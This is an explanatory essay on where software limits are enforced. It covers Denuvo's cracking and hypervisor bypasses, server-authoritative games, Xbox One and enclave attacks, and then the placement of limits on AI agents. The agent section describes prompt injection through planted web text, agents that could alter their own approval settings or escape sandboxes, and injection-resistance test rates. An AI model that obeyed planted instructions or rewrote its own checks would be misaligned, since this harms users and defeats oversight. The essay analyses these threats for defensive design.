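From 2020 to 2025, most protected games remained uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked long after release. But according to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were actively working on cracking Denuvo in that period, first Empress and then voices38. Removing it from a single game could take months of skilled and mostly unpaid work, and the next game required much of that work again. Denuvo had come close to the design in which one break doesn't defeat the protection everywhere. It had also become so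 tedious to break that the fraction of users in Biddle and colleagues' first assumption shrank almost to nothing. But protection that depends on the patience of two people can end without warning. Empress announced her retirement on 1 December 2025, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* (2026).

That same month a group called MKDev published a bypass for the game *Persona 5 Royal*, along with documentation of how it worked. The bypass used a hypervisor to answer Denuvo's checks from beneath Windows. Other people applied the method to more games, and it worked on nearly all of them. It took less work than traditional cracking because people mostly needed to know which answers to fake, instead of having to unravel each game separately. A group called DenuvOwO was soon releasing dozens of bypasses a day, according to TechSpot, many of them for games that had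 resisted cracking for years.

New games were no better protected. Pirates had copies of *Resident Evil Requiem* within about an hour of its release in early 2026, and of *Crimson Desert* on its first day. By spring, Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* found no Denuvo game for PCs without a crack or a bypass, except a few virtual-reality games. It relied on a piracy forum's list, which may count a barely working bypass as a success.

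To use the bypass, people had to switch off several Windows security features and install a driver, written by strangers, that had complete control of the computer. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reported that machines with Intel processors suffered from crashes and poor performance, and that a piracy forum warned its members that a flaw in the driver could give an attacker undetectable access. Early versions also required users to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer, and some distributors refused to carry the bypasses until a later version dropped that requirement. Cautious pirates preferred cracks by voices38, who still removed Denuvo in the traditional way, which required no changes to Windows.

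### Irdeto's response

Irdeto promised updated protection that would not slow games down. According to TechSpot, it also said it would not run that protection beneath Windows, where the attackers' code ran, which limited its options. HotHardware suggested that Denuvo could look for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, such as operations that take slightly too long, and relayed an unconfirmed report that some games would require an online check every 14 days. Either measure would inconvenience paying customers. The strengthened protection first shipped with a collection of *Mega Man* games, where it delayed the bypass by days instead of hours.

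A more serious attempt came in October 2026, when the usual bypass failed on *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*. Neither Irdeto nor the game's developer explained why, but according to DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe*, outside observers concluded that Denuvo had closed the gap. GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* (2026) reported an improved bypass by the end of the month and a full crack in November. The update held for a few weeks, whereas many games in the previous six months had lasted only hours.

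Meanwhile, the company had sued voices38 under section 1201 in a federal court in California on 14 September 2026, over 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believed this was its first case against a cracker in a US court. Denuvo owns none of the games, so it relied on the provision that lets any injured party sue. It did not know who voices38 was, but its complaint listed a Discord user number, a Reddit account and seven profiles on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The Steam profiles could help identify voices38, since a cracker has to obtain a game before cracking it and purchases leave payment records. Valve, which runs Steam, and Reddit declined to hand over account details without a legal order, and Discord did not reply, according to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*.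 Frank (2026), in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*, reported that the court approved nine requests for data in October, although Denuvo had originally wanted 46.

The suit had an effect before the court decided anything. DenuvOwO, which had bypassed the protection in more than 60 games, disbanded in September. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Voices38 published nothing for about a month, which led to speculation that the lawsuit had worked, but returned with new cracks by 21 October. In November voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release. The hypervisor method was public by then and remained available after the group that had used it most disbanded, much as DeCSS remained available after the judgment against *2600*.

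At the end of November 2026, Denuvo was weaker than in 2023 but stronger than in the spring. New games could still be cracked within weeks, and Irdeto had shown that it could repair the protection, but not that a repair would last. A new Windows feature may help. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026), published on 17 November, announced a way for programs to check whether a computer's security features are switched on. The check combines eight existing protections, including Secure Boot, into one result, and each developer decides what to do with a computer that fails. A game could refuse to start on a machine set up for a bypass, unless the hypervisor could fake this result too. Microsoft planned a full launch in 2027, and Denuvo had not said whether it would use the feature.

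### What a delay is worth

Irdeto could reply that Denuvo never needed to prevent copying permanently. Publishers earn most of a big game's revenue soon after release, so protection that holds for three months may be enough, even if everyone can copy the game after that.

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied how cracks affect game revenue in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2024). His sample was 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Crackers had defeated some within weeks, while others had held for at least 12 weeks. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he estimated them from public figures such as the number of new player reviews, then checked whether revenue fell below its expected course after a crack appeared. According to Tom's Hardware, a game cracked early lost about 20 per cent of its revenue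 over the first 12 weeks, with the loss beginning around the date of the crack. After 12 weeks, a crack made almost no difference to revenue.

The strongest part of this evidence is that the losses begin when a game is cracked. A plain comparison of cracked and uncracked games would be much weaker, because crackers choose their targets and may prefer games that sell unusually well or fade unusually fast. Estimates based on reviews are also rough, since they miss buyers who don't write reviews. The result covers only games that already had Denuvo and leaves out customers who refused to buy a game because of the protection, so it cannot show how much a publisher gains overall by adding it.

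Suppose a game would earn 50 million dollars in its first 12 weeks if nobody could pirate it. By Volckmann's estimate, an early crack would cost the publisher about 10 million. If Denuvo holds for 12 weeks on nine releases out of ten, it saves an average of 9 million per game, before the licence fee and any lost customers. If every game is cracked within hours, as many were in the spring of 2026, the saving is close to zero, unless many pirates are unwilling to switch off their computer's defences. *Phantom Blade Zero* falls somewhere between these two cases. It had sold more than 4 million copies across PCs and consoles by early November, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*, but nobody can know what it would have sold with an earlier crack or with none.

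Some publishers act as if copy protection preserves little revenue after a game's first 12 weeks. They have removed Denuvo from games such as *Resident Evil Village* some time after release, when it may still cost money and annoy players. Removing it also addresses players' complaints that its constant checks make games stutter, though Denuvo denies that it affects performance, and their worry that a game which must contact a server will stop working when the company switches the server off.

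The same reasoning explains why DRM has suited some industries better than others. A live football match loses most of its value at the final whistle, so a broadcaster needs protection that lasts about two hours. A new game needs protection for a few months. A song can sell for decades, so three months of protection covers little of that time, but buyers have to put up with the restrictions for as long as they own the song.

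## When have limits on users' devices held?

Some limits on users' devices have held. Operators of online games have ruled out whole classes of cheating, mostly by moving decisions about what is allowed off the player's computer. Microsoft's Xbox One makes those decisions on the console itself, and more than twelve years passed before anyone publicly broke into its lowest layer.

### Letting the server decide

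In the simplest design for a multiplayer game, each player's client reports its character's position to the server. Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)* describes how an altered client can abuse this by reporting that its player is at (10,10) and, a second later, at (20,10), even if there is a wall in between or no character can run that fast. The server accepts the position from the player's machine, just as the web shop accepted the price from the buyer's.

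In a server-authoritative game, the client sends only what the player wants to do. If the player is at (10,10) and the client requests a move one square to the right, the server calculates the new position, (11,10), and sends it back. The client can't report that the player is at (20,10) because the server doesn't accept positions from clients. An altered client can send ten move requests in a second, but the server will carry out only five if the rules allow five squares a second. If there is a wall at (12,10), the character stops at (11,10), whatever the player's screen shows.

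Shots work the same way. The client reports that the player fired in a certain direction, not that the shot hit Anna. The server draws a line from the shooter's position and checks whether it reaches Anna before it reaches a wall. If it does, the server reduces her health, which it also stores. The time of the shot should come from the server too. *Cheating in Multiplayer Games* (Mount, 2013) describes cheaters who wait to see an opponent's move and then send their own with an earlier timestamp, which doesn't work if the server goes by the order in which messages arrive.

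If the client stored Anna's health, she could block the messages that report damage instead of changing the number, as Kirmse (1997) pointed out in *Security in Online Games*. Kirmse was one of the two main developers of *Meridian 59*, an early online role-playing game, and learned from a mistake in it how complete the server's checks have to be. New players divided points among their character's attributes, and the server checked that the values were legal. The developers changed the selection method but forgot to change the check. Somebody altered the client to send enormous values and shared it, and "godlike characters" were soon wandering around the world. The developers then had the server check the total of the values against the limit. Within a week, somebody had found values whose total was too large for the server to store, so it wrapped around to a number within the limit.

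Server authority also adds delay. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server and the reply takes another 50, the character moves a tenth of a second after the player presses the key, which is noticeable. Gambetta considers a half-second delay unplayable. Roblox's *Security and cheat mitigation tactics*, a guide for game developers on its platform, describes the usual remedy. The client predicts the result of each key press and shows it immediately, and the server corrects the prediction if it is wrong. A player who tampers with the prediction changes only their own screen, because the server never uses the prediction.

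Kirmse described a design for fast action games in which the client moves the character immediately and the server can check the distance between successive positions. If the limit is five squares a second, this check catches the jump to (20,10) but not a client that walks four squares through a wall. Checking every move against every wall often took too much computation at the time, so Kirmse suggested checking a random sample of moves.

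### Keeping secrets off the client

Server authority stops players from changing the game, but they can still read whatever the server sends them. If the server sends all players' positions to every client, and each client hides opponents by drawing walls in front of them, a cheater can make the walls transparent. The server won't detect this, because the cheater's moves are all legal.

The solution, which Mount calls on-demand loading, is for the server to send secret information only when the player is entitled to it. This is easy in online poker, where the server can hold back the other players' cards until the end of the hand. It is harder in a shooting game, because the server has to send an opponent's position slightly before they come round the corner, or they will appear out of nowhere. If the server sends it a tenth of a second early, a cheater can see an opponent who runs five squares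 a second half a square early, which is much less useful than seeing the whole map.

Mount also mentions encrypting the secret information on the client, which makes it harder to find but has the same weakness as the encrypted atlas. Kirmse thought tampering with the client was almost impossible to prevent and advised limiting the information the client has, although fetching more data from the server slows the game down.

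### Legal moves by illegitimate means

The server can check whether a move is legal, but not whether a person or a program chose it. An aimbot is a program that finds opponents in the data on the player's machine and aims for the player. Withholding the positions of hidden opponents doesn't stop it, because it can still aim at visible ones. The server can look for players who shoot too well to be human, but Mount notes that an aimbot set to play just above expert level would defeat any such analysis. The server also can't detect two players in a match telling each other their positions by phone.

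Other bots repeat a profitable action, such as collecting gold, faster than any person could. Kirmse proposed having the client enforce a minimum time between actions, but a cheater can remove any limit the client enforces. A server can enforce this limit reliably. A bot that stays within it can still play all night, and some designers don't object to that.

Because server checks leave gaps, some game operators also check the player's machine. Roblox offers developers an optional service that rates how far a device can be trusted when its owner joins a game. A developer might allow only trusted devices to trade valuable items. Roblox warns that this does not replace checks on the server, since a cheat that exploits a missing server check works just as well from a trusted device. How reliable the rating is depends on whether the machine's owner can fake it, which depends on the hardware.

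### How Microsoft protected the Xbox One

A console maker can't easily move every decision to a server, because the game runs on the console. It also has a strong reason to worry about piracy, because it often sells the console at a loss and earns the money back on games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Microsoft's Tony Chen noted that people had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games.

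The Xbox team treated the console's owner as the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the team trusted only the main chip, because its parts were so small that altering them would cost too much, and assumed that an owner could replace or imitate everything else, including the disk and the memory. The team aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible.

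When the console is switched on, a small security processor inside the chip runs the boot ROM, a program built into the silicon that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM loads the next program from ordinary storage and runs it only if it carries Microsoft's digital signature. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the games. An owner can replace any program in storage but can't sign the replacement. The boot ROM comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor because it runs at every start, it contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, and the owner can't edit it.

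The chip also limits what an attacker gains from breaking a later stage. It makes each key available only at the stage that needs it, and only the boot ROM can access the most important one. It encrypts games in memory with a different key from the one used on the disc. Fuses, tiny switches that the chip can set only once, help stop the owner from going back to an older version of the software with a known flaw. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, reports that keys change between versions, so breaking one version does not help an attacker decrypt or run later updates. Microsoft could therefore repair every layer except the boot ROM.

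### The break of March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, the security researcher who gave that talk, attacked the boot ROM. He made the processor malfunction by briefly disturbing its power supply at two moments during start-up. The first disturbance switched off a protection, and the second made the processor run his code before it had checked any signatures. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each disturbance worked about once in 100 attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took far more restarts, up to millions. Microsoft had disabled the signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's progress, so Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments.

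The attack gives full control of the Xbox One and access to its encrypted games. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) notes that Microsoft can't repair the affected consoles because it can't change their boot ROM. But Pure Xbox (2026) reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) states that Microsoft had added protection against this kind of interference to the X. In effect, Microsoft updated the one layer it couldn't change on existing consoles by selling a new model.

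TechSpot called the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences. Others had already got past some of its software defences. In a forum thread, crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a commenter who had worked on an earlier exploit said that it never reached the system running beneath the games. According to the same thread, people had already extracted decrypted games, so the twelve years measure only how long it took to gain full control.

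A decrypted console game is also less useful to a pirate than a decrypted film. The film plays on any computer, but the game won't run on an unmodified Xbox One, which rejects programs without a valid signature. In the earlier example, ten unprotected copies were enough to spread a film, but each console pirate also needs a modified console. Gaasedelen's method requires soldering extra electronics to the circuit board. Even if somebody else had already found the timing, 10,000 attempts at one restart per second would take nearly three hours.

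People also had little reason to break into the Xbox One. The first Xbox had a single lock against copied games, amateur programs and Linux, so three groups worked on breaking it, according to XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. On the Xbox One, Microsoft has offered an official developer mode since 2016, which lets owners install their own programs. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* relays the argument that this removed the main motive for breaking in. Kotaku also reports that Sony's PlayStation 4 sold twice as many units as the Xbox One and was considered broken by 2016, although Chen's 2019 abstract still counted it as secure. One console is not enough evidence to tell how much of its success came from good engineering and how much from a lack of interest.

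### Consoles that fell sooner

In September 2026, hackers released a method that works on the PlayStation 5 and starts in the console's own web browser, so it requires no soldering. People soon used it to pirate games. Barr (2026) linked the effort put into such methods to Sony's announcement that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028 (*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*). Sony's defence now relies largely on its servers and updates. Harper (2026) warned in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* that Sony can permanently ban both the account and the console, and that new games may need a later version of the system software than the method supports.

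Nintendo's Switch 2 followed in October. Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to break in through a programming app from Nintendo's online shop. The work took about two weeks, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026). Owners have to repeat the process after every restart, and it doesn't reach the kernel or yet allow copied commercial games to run, according to Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026). The app soon disappeared from the shop, though installed copies still work. Nintendo could fix a flaw in the first Switch's boot ROM only in consoles it built later, so those from 2017 and some from 2018 remain permanently vulnerable.

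Coding agents like Codex make flaws easier to find, which weakens protections that rely mainly on attackers getting bored, as Denuvo did. They help less when a device's owner has to solder parts to a circuit board.

### Attestation and secure enclaves

Chip makers have built a similar trusted core into ordinary servers and added a way for outsiders to check what is running on them. The processor encrypts the memory of a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, with a key it does not reveal, so the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's owner should see only scrambled data. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects an entire virtual machine, the simulated computer that cloud companies rent out.

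Suppose a hospital rents such a machine to analyse patient records and doesn't want the cloud company to read them. The limit applies to the cloud company, so its computer is the client, even though it is in a data centre. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a measurement, a short number that changes if any part of the loaded software changes. The hospital sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The chip puts this number, the measurement and the version of its own internal software into a report, and signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that the random number is the one it sent, that the measurement matches the software it prepared, and that the chip's software is up to date. It sends the key that decrypts the patient records only if all four checks pass.

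This process is called attestation. If the cloud company alters the software, the measurement changes, and if it replays an old report, the report contains the wrong random number. In the atlas example, replay worked because the customer controlled the source of the random numbers, but here the hospital chooses the number on its own machine.

The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or staff, but it does have to trust AMD. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, this means AMD must not have put a backdoor in the chip, must keep its root keys secret and must issue genuine certificates, and the software on its security processor must have no exploitable flaws. Attestation shows only which program the machine loaded, so the attestation report will still be valid if the hospital's own software sends the records to the wrong address.

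In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on such enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address is encrypted identically every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. An older Intel enclave for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. A software update won't be enough to fix current designs, because the processor's hardware has to change.

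*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail, besides exposing the data on one machine, recovered a complete key from Intel's attestation system. Until the manufacturer withdraws such a key, anyone who has it can sign reports for software that isn't running in an enclave at all, and so deceive people who never used the machine it came from. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes a new attack on Milan, one generation of AMD's server processors, that works entirely through software and extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Because the chip derives a separate key for each version of its internal software, an attacker with the secret can make a compromised machine appear fully updated.

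AMD has added a start-up check for one form of memory tampering, and the chip's report shows whether the check was completed. At least one cheap device for older memory modules evades this check. *TEE Anchor* points out that attackers need physical access to install such a device, so machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. One response is to vouch for a machine's location as well as its chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected machine is in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running the machine endorse it. These measures help against outsiders with a stolen key or a server at home. But the hospital then has to trust the cloud company to guard the building, and enclaves were supposed to reduce that kind of trust.

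Enclaves work best when the machine's owner doesn't want to tamper with it, or would lose their business if caught. They protect less well against a determined owner at home, who has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Proposals to build limits into AI chips face the same problem.

### Conditions for control at a distance

The table lists five conditions that helped vendors keep control of machines they had sold. Requiring a connection to the vendor's server helps most when the server supplies something the owner wants and can't produce, such as the other players in a match. If it supplies only permission to continue, an attacker can remove the request or fake the reply, as with the atlas licence.

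| Condition | How it helps | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor controls the lowest layer | The owner can't deceive the check from beneath | Xbox One until March 2026 | Denuvo on Windows, once attackers used hypervisors |
| The device keeps needing the vendor's server | The vendor can refuse service, and the owner can't alter what stays on the server | Server-authoritative games | Films on DVD |
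| Renewability | A break works only until the next repair | Later boot stages of the Xbox One | Boot ROMs of the 2013 Xbox One and the earliest Switch consoles |
| A break is costly to repeat on each device | One expert's success does not open everyone's machine | Xbox One, where each owner has to solder | DVDs after DeCSS, and the PlayStation 5 in 2026 |
| Little reward for breaking | Fewer skilled people try | Xbox One with its developer mode | The first Xbox, which gave three groups a reason to attack one lock |

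## Where does each limit on an AI agent run, and who controls that machine?

Microsoft put nearly all of the Xbox One's defences in one machine. Agency limits, which restrict what an AI system does on its own, run on several machines, often with different owners.

### Limits in the model and the wrapper

Developers train some limits into the weights, such as refusing a request or asking the user before acting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent the company trained to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, and before every financial transaction. OpenAI thought flaws in the test made the 91 per cent figure lower than the true rate.

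Trained limits run wherever the weights run, and they have no enforcement point of their own because training adds no separate code. For example, when a model trained to pause before a purchase writes "Shall I pay for this flight?", the pause depends on the wrapper showing the question to a person and waiting. If the wrapper's owner has programmed it to answer "yes", the model carries on as if the user had agreed.

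The deployer puts most other limits into the wrapper. The system prompt may tell the model never to spend more than 300. The model will usually comply, but no program compares the price with 300. Leaving out the payment tool is a firmer limit, because a payment request then has no effect. A cap on steps is a counter in the developer's own program. OpenAI's guide for developers includes sample code that stops an agent after 20 responses. An approval dialog is also a few lines of that program. One of OpenAI's samples prints the code that the model has written and runs it only if a person types "yes".

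### Limits below and beyond the wrapper

A wrapper can check only the tool calls that pass through it. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on coding agents, gives the example of a rule that blocks any command starting with a particular deletion instruction. A script can still delete the same files, because the wrapper checks only the command that starts the script. The slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents.

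A sandbox works one layer lower, in the operating system, which restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's programs and any programs they start can reach. Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent Claude Code in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxed commands can change files only in the current folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that enforces a list of approved addresses. Anthropic considers both restrictions necessary. Without the network restriction, a compromised agent could send out the user's secret keys, and without the file restriction, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. All of this runs on the user's own computer, and the user chooses the folders and addresses. According to the UT Austin slides, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

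Other limits run on the provider's servers. Classifiers are programs, often smaller models, that scan requests and outputs for signs of misuse or attack. The provider also checks who holds an account and how much they use it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives a limit of 40 messages a month for Plus subscribers and 400 for Pro subscribers, along with a list of websites that the agent would not visit. The page covers a 2025 agent that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work.

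Finally, some limits run on machines that neither the provider nor the deployer controls. A bank decides whether to pay, and an airline's server decides which seats are for sale and at what price. The table lists all of these limits and, where a limit can run on different machines, who owns each machine.

| Limit | Where the check runs | Who owns that machine | What the owner must do to remove it |
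|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Wherever the weights run | The provider of a closed model, or whoever runs an open-weight model | Retrain or edit the weights |
| Trained habit of asking | Wherever the weights run, but the wrapper has to wait for the answer | The same, plus the wrapper's owner | Change the weights, or have the wrapper supply the answer |
| Instructions in the system prompt | The wrapper inserts the text, and the model may or may not follow it | The deployer, or the user if the wrapper runs on their computer | Edit the text |
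| Choice of tools | The wrapper, or the provider's servers for tools hosted there | The deployer or user, or the provider | Add the tool |
| Cap on steps or spending | The wrapper's loop, or the provider's servers if the cap applies to an account | The deployer or user, or the provider | Change a number |
| Approval dialog | The wrapper | The deployer or user | Change a setting or remove the dialog |
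| Sandbox and network allowlist | The operating system of the machine that runs the tools, or a proxy next to it | The user for a laptop, the provider or deployer for a hosted sandbox | Change a setting, or run the tools elsewhere |
| Provider's classifier | The provider's servers | The provider | Switch it off (a customer can only choose another model) |
| Account checks and rate limits | The provider's servers | The provider | Change the account's status or quota (a customer can only ask, or go elsewhere) |
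| Permission held by an outside service | The service's servers, such as a bank's | The service | Change its rules (a customer can loosen only what the service lets them) |

### The parties a limit may restrain

OpenAI's system card sorts its agent's risks into planted instructions, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from the user. Each risk comes from a different party, which may or may not control the machine where a limit runs.

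The deployer or user may want an agent to have more autonomy than the rule-setter allows. For example, a provider may forbid its agent to gamble with a customer's money, or an employer may forbid staff to let an agent publish anything. Deployers and users often own the machine that runs the wrapper, and with an open-weight model they can own every machine involved, including the one that runs the model.

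In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. A hotel review, for example, might include an instruction to send the user's passport number to a certain address. The outsider can add text to the model's input but normally controls none of the machines involved.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, for example by booking 12 May when the user asked for 21 May. It normally doesn't control the machine it runs on, but it can gain control if its tools can change the software or settings that restrict it.

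### How one limit can be both server-side and client-side

Whether a limit counts as client-side depends on whom it is meant to restrain. Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent on a laptop, and the agent's wrapper asks for approval before running any command. That rule is stored in a settings file on the laptop.

This limit is client-side with respect to the programmer, who can edit the file. The UT Austin instructor did so on a personal laptop, approving every command in advance except about 20 well-known disastrous ones. The UT Austin slides present this as a calculated risk and advise students not to start there.

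The same dialog is a server-side check against an attacker who writes a malicious web page, because the attacker can't edit the file or press the button. The attacker's remaining options are to get the model to propose a harmful command that looks harmless, or to rely on a programmer who has stopped reading the dialogs. Anthropic calls this inattention approval fatigue and cites it as a reason to use sandboxes, which reduce the number of questions.

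The dialog is a server-side check on the agent only if the agent's tools can't alter the settings file or the wrapper. An agent that can write anywhere on the disc could change its own rules, either by mistake or by following instructions on a web page. The dialog would then be a client-side check, even though the programmer owns the laptop.

An employer who wants to restrict the programmer needs the limits to run on a machine the programmer doesn't control. Claude Code lets an organisation set rules that take priority over the user's own files, which helps if the organisation also administers the laptop. A hosted product makes this simpler. With the 2025 ChatGPT agent, the owner of a company's account could switch the agent off or limit it to certain roles, and employees had no file to edit.

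A trained limit can also be client-side or server-side, depending on whether the person it restricts can edit the model's weights. When a closed model refuses a request, the refusal is server-side against everyone outside the company, because nobody else can edit the weights. That doesn't make it reliable, since the model bases its decision on text that the user or an outsider wrote. In OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in the agent's visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95 per cent of cases but resisted only 67 per cent of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data before leaking it. In an open-weight model, the same refusal is client-side against the person who downloaded the model, but still server-side against whoever wrote a web page that the model reads.

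### Booking a flight in a hosted product

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book and pay for a flight to Lisbon on 21 May that costs no more than 300. The agent finds one for 240.

If the traveller uses a product such as ChatGPT, nearly all the limits run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's servers check the account, run the model, apply the classifiers and control which tools the agent has, so the traveller can't add a tool or raise a quota. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which visits websites for the user, also runs on a remote computer.

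OpenAI, however, can change these limits at any time. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could search for flights but could not sign in to a website or pay, so it stopped when a task needed either step. In August OpenAI added signing in. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a form that the agent can't see. After this change, OpenAI warned that users might still have to complete the last step of a transaction themselves.

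The payment could go through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 and describes in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). At first it is available only to US Pro subscribers, through an agent product called dots. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the traveller would see the items, the total of 240 and the chosen card, and approve the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay. The agent never has the real card number, so a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it.

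The fingerprint scan runs on the traveller's own device, so it is a client-side check on the traveller. This matters little because the scan mainly protects the traveller's money. It is a server-side check on the agent, which does not control the device.

### Booking it through an API

Now suppose a small travel company builds the agent itself and calls OpenAI's model through the API. The account checks, rate limits, classifiers and trained behaviour still run on OpenAI's servers. The system prompt, the list of tools, the step cap, the approval dialog and the browser move to the travel company's machines. OpenAI's guide describes the division: "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup."

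OpenAI advises developers to ask the user for approval immediately before every financial transaction, and to rely on an earlier instruction only for lesser steps, such as signing in to a site that the user asked the agent to visit. It also warns that "the model's request to act is not user permission", and that instructions to the model don't replace checks in the program. The travel company has to write those checks into its own program. OpenAI's servers receive only what that program sends back, so OpenAI can't tell whether a person approved the payment or the program did.

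Sometimes the two companies share a check. OpenAI's API can attach a safety check to an action that the model proposes, and OpenAI's sample program stops when it receives one. The warning comes from OpenAI's servers, but the travel company's program has to stop the purchase, because the click that buys the ticket would happen in that company's browser. MITRE's login example split its check in the same way.

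An approval dialog can also be in the wrong place. If the travel company gives the model a tool that runs whole scripts, one script can choose a seat, fill in the passenger's details and press the payment button, so a person who approves the script approves all three actions. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that a script can call.

Whether the traveller can bypass these limits depends on where the wrapper runs. If it runs on the travel company's server, the traveller can't skip the dialog. If the company ships the wrapper as a program for the traveller's computer, the traveller can alter it, as with any other client. In both cases, OpenAI has to rely on the travel company.

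### Booking it on downloaded weights

In the third version, the traveller downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home with their own wrapper. No provider checks an account, counts messages or scans the output. The trained refusals and the habit of asking still operate at first because they are part of the weights, but the traveller can change the weights. The traveller also decides which tools, caps, dialogs and sandbox to keep.

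These limits may still be worth keeping. A careful traveller can put the agent in a sandbox and require approval for every payment, and both measures will work against a malicious web page or a mistaken date. When people set rules for their own agent, their home computer acts as the server, because the person who sets the rules also controls the machine that enforces them. However, none of these limits can restrain the traveller, who can turn them off.

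The airline's rules don't depend on where the agent runs. If the airline's server sets the fare at 240, no change to the model or the wrapper will lower it. The airline can also try to turn agents away, as eBay has done with certain AI agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Such restrictions are harder to enforce against an agent running at home, because the website has to recognise it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from. Neither a home-made agent nor an ordinary person's browser can produce that signature, so a missing signature doesn't identify an agent.

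### The bank's approval

In all three versions, a payment request has to reach the bank that issued the traveller's card. The bank's own server decides whether to pay 240 to the airline, and it can decline if the account lacks the money or the payment looks fraudulent. Someone who alters the wrapper or the weights can send a different request but can't approve the payment.

In Britain and the European Union, the bank usually has to ask the customer as well. Payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). Pinsent Masons describes this as a check on at least two of three independent things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they possess (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Ashurst, also a law firm, thinks the requirement applies when an AI agent initiates the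 payment or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later. So the bank might show the amount in its app and wait for the traveller's fingerprint, whether the request came from ChatGPT, the travel company or a computer at home.

American banks may verify customers less often. For ChatGPT Wallet, a bank may verify the customer once, when they add the card, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. The fingerprint scan for each purchase is part of OpenAI's product, so a traveller who switched to a downloaded model would lose that check, though the bank would still decide whether to pay.

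The bank's check also depends on what the traveller gives the agent. If the agent has the traveller's banking password and can read the codes sent to the traveller's phone, it can pass the check without the traveller, even though the check still runs on the bank's server. A fingerprint is harder to hand over than a password or a code.

Even an honest approval covers only what the bank can see. If the agent books a flight for 12 May instead of 21 May, the bank sees an ordinary payment to a real airline. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, raised the same problem when Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026. Visa settles disputes by asking whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). Forestell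 said this might have to change for cases in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa's own account of the partnership describes payment tokens that work only for a specific agent and use.

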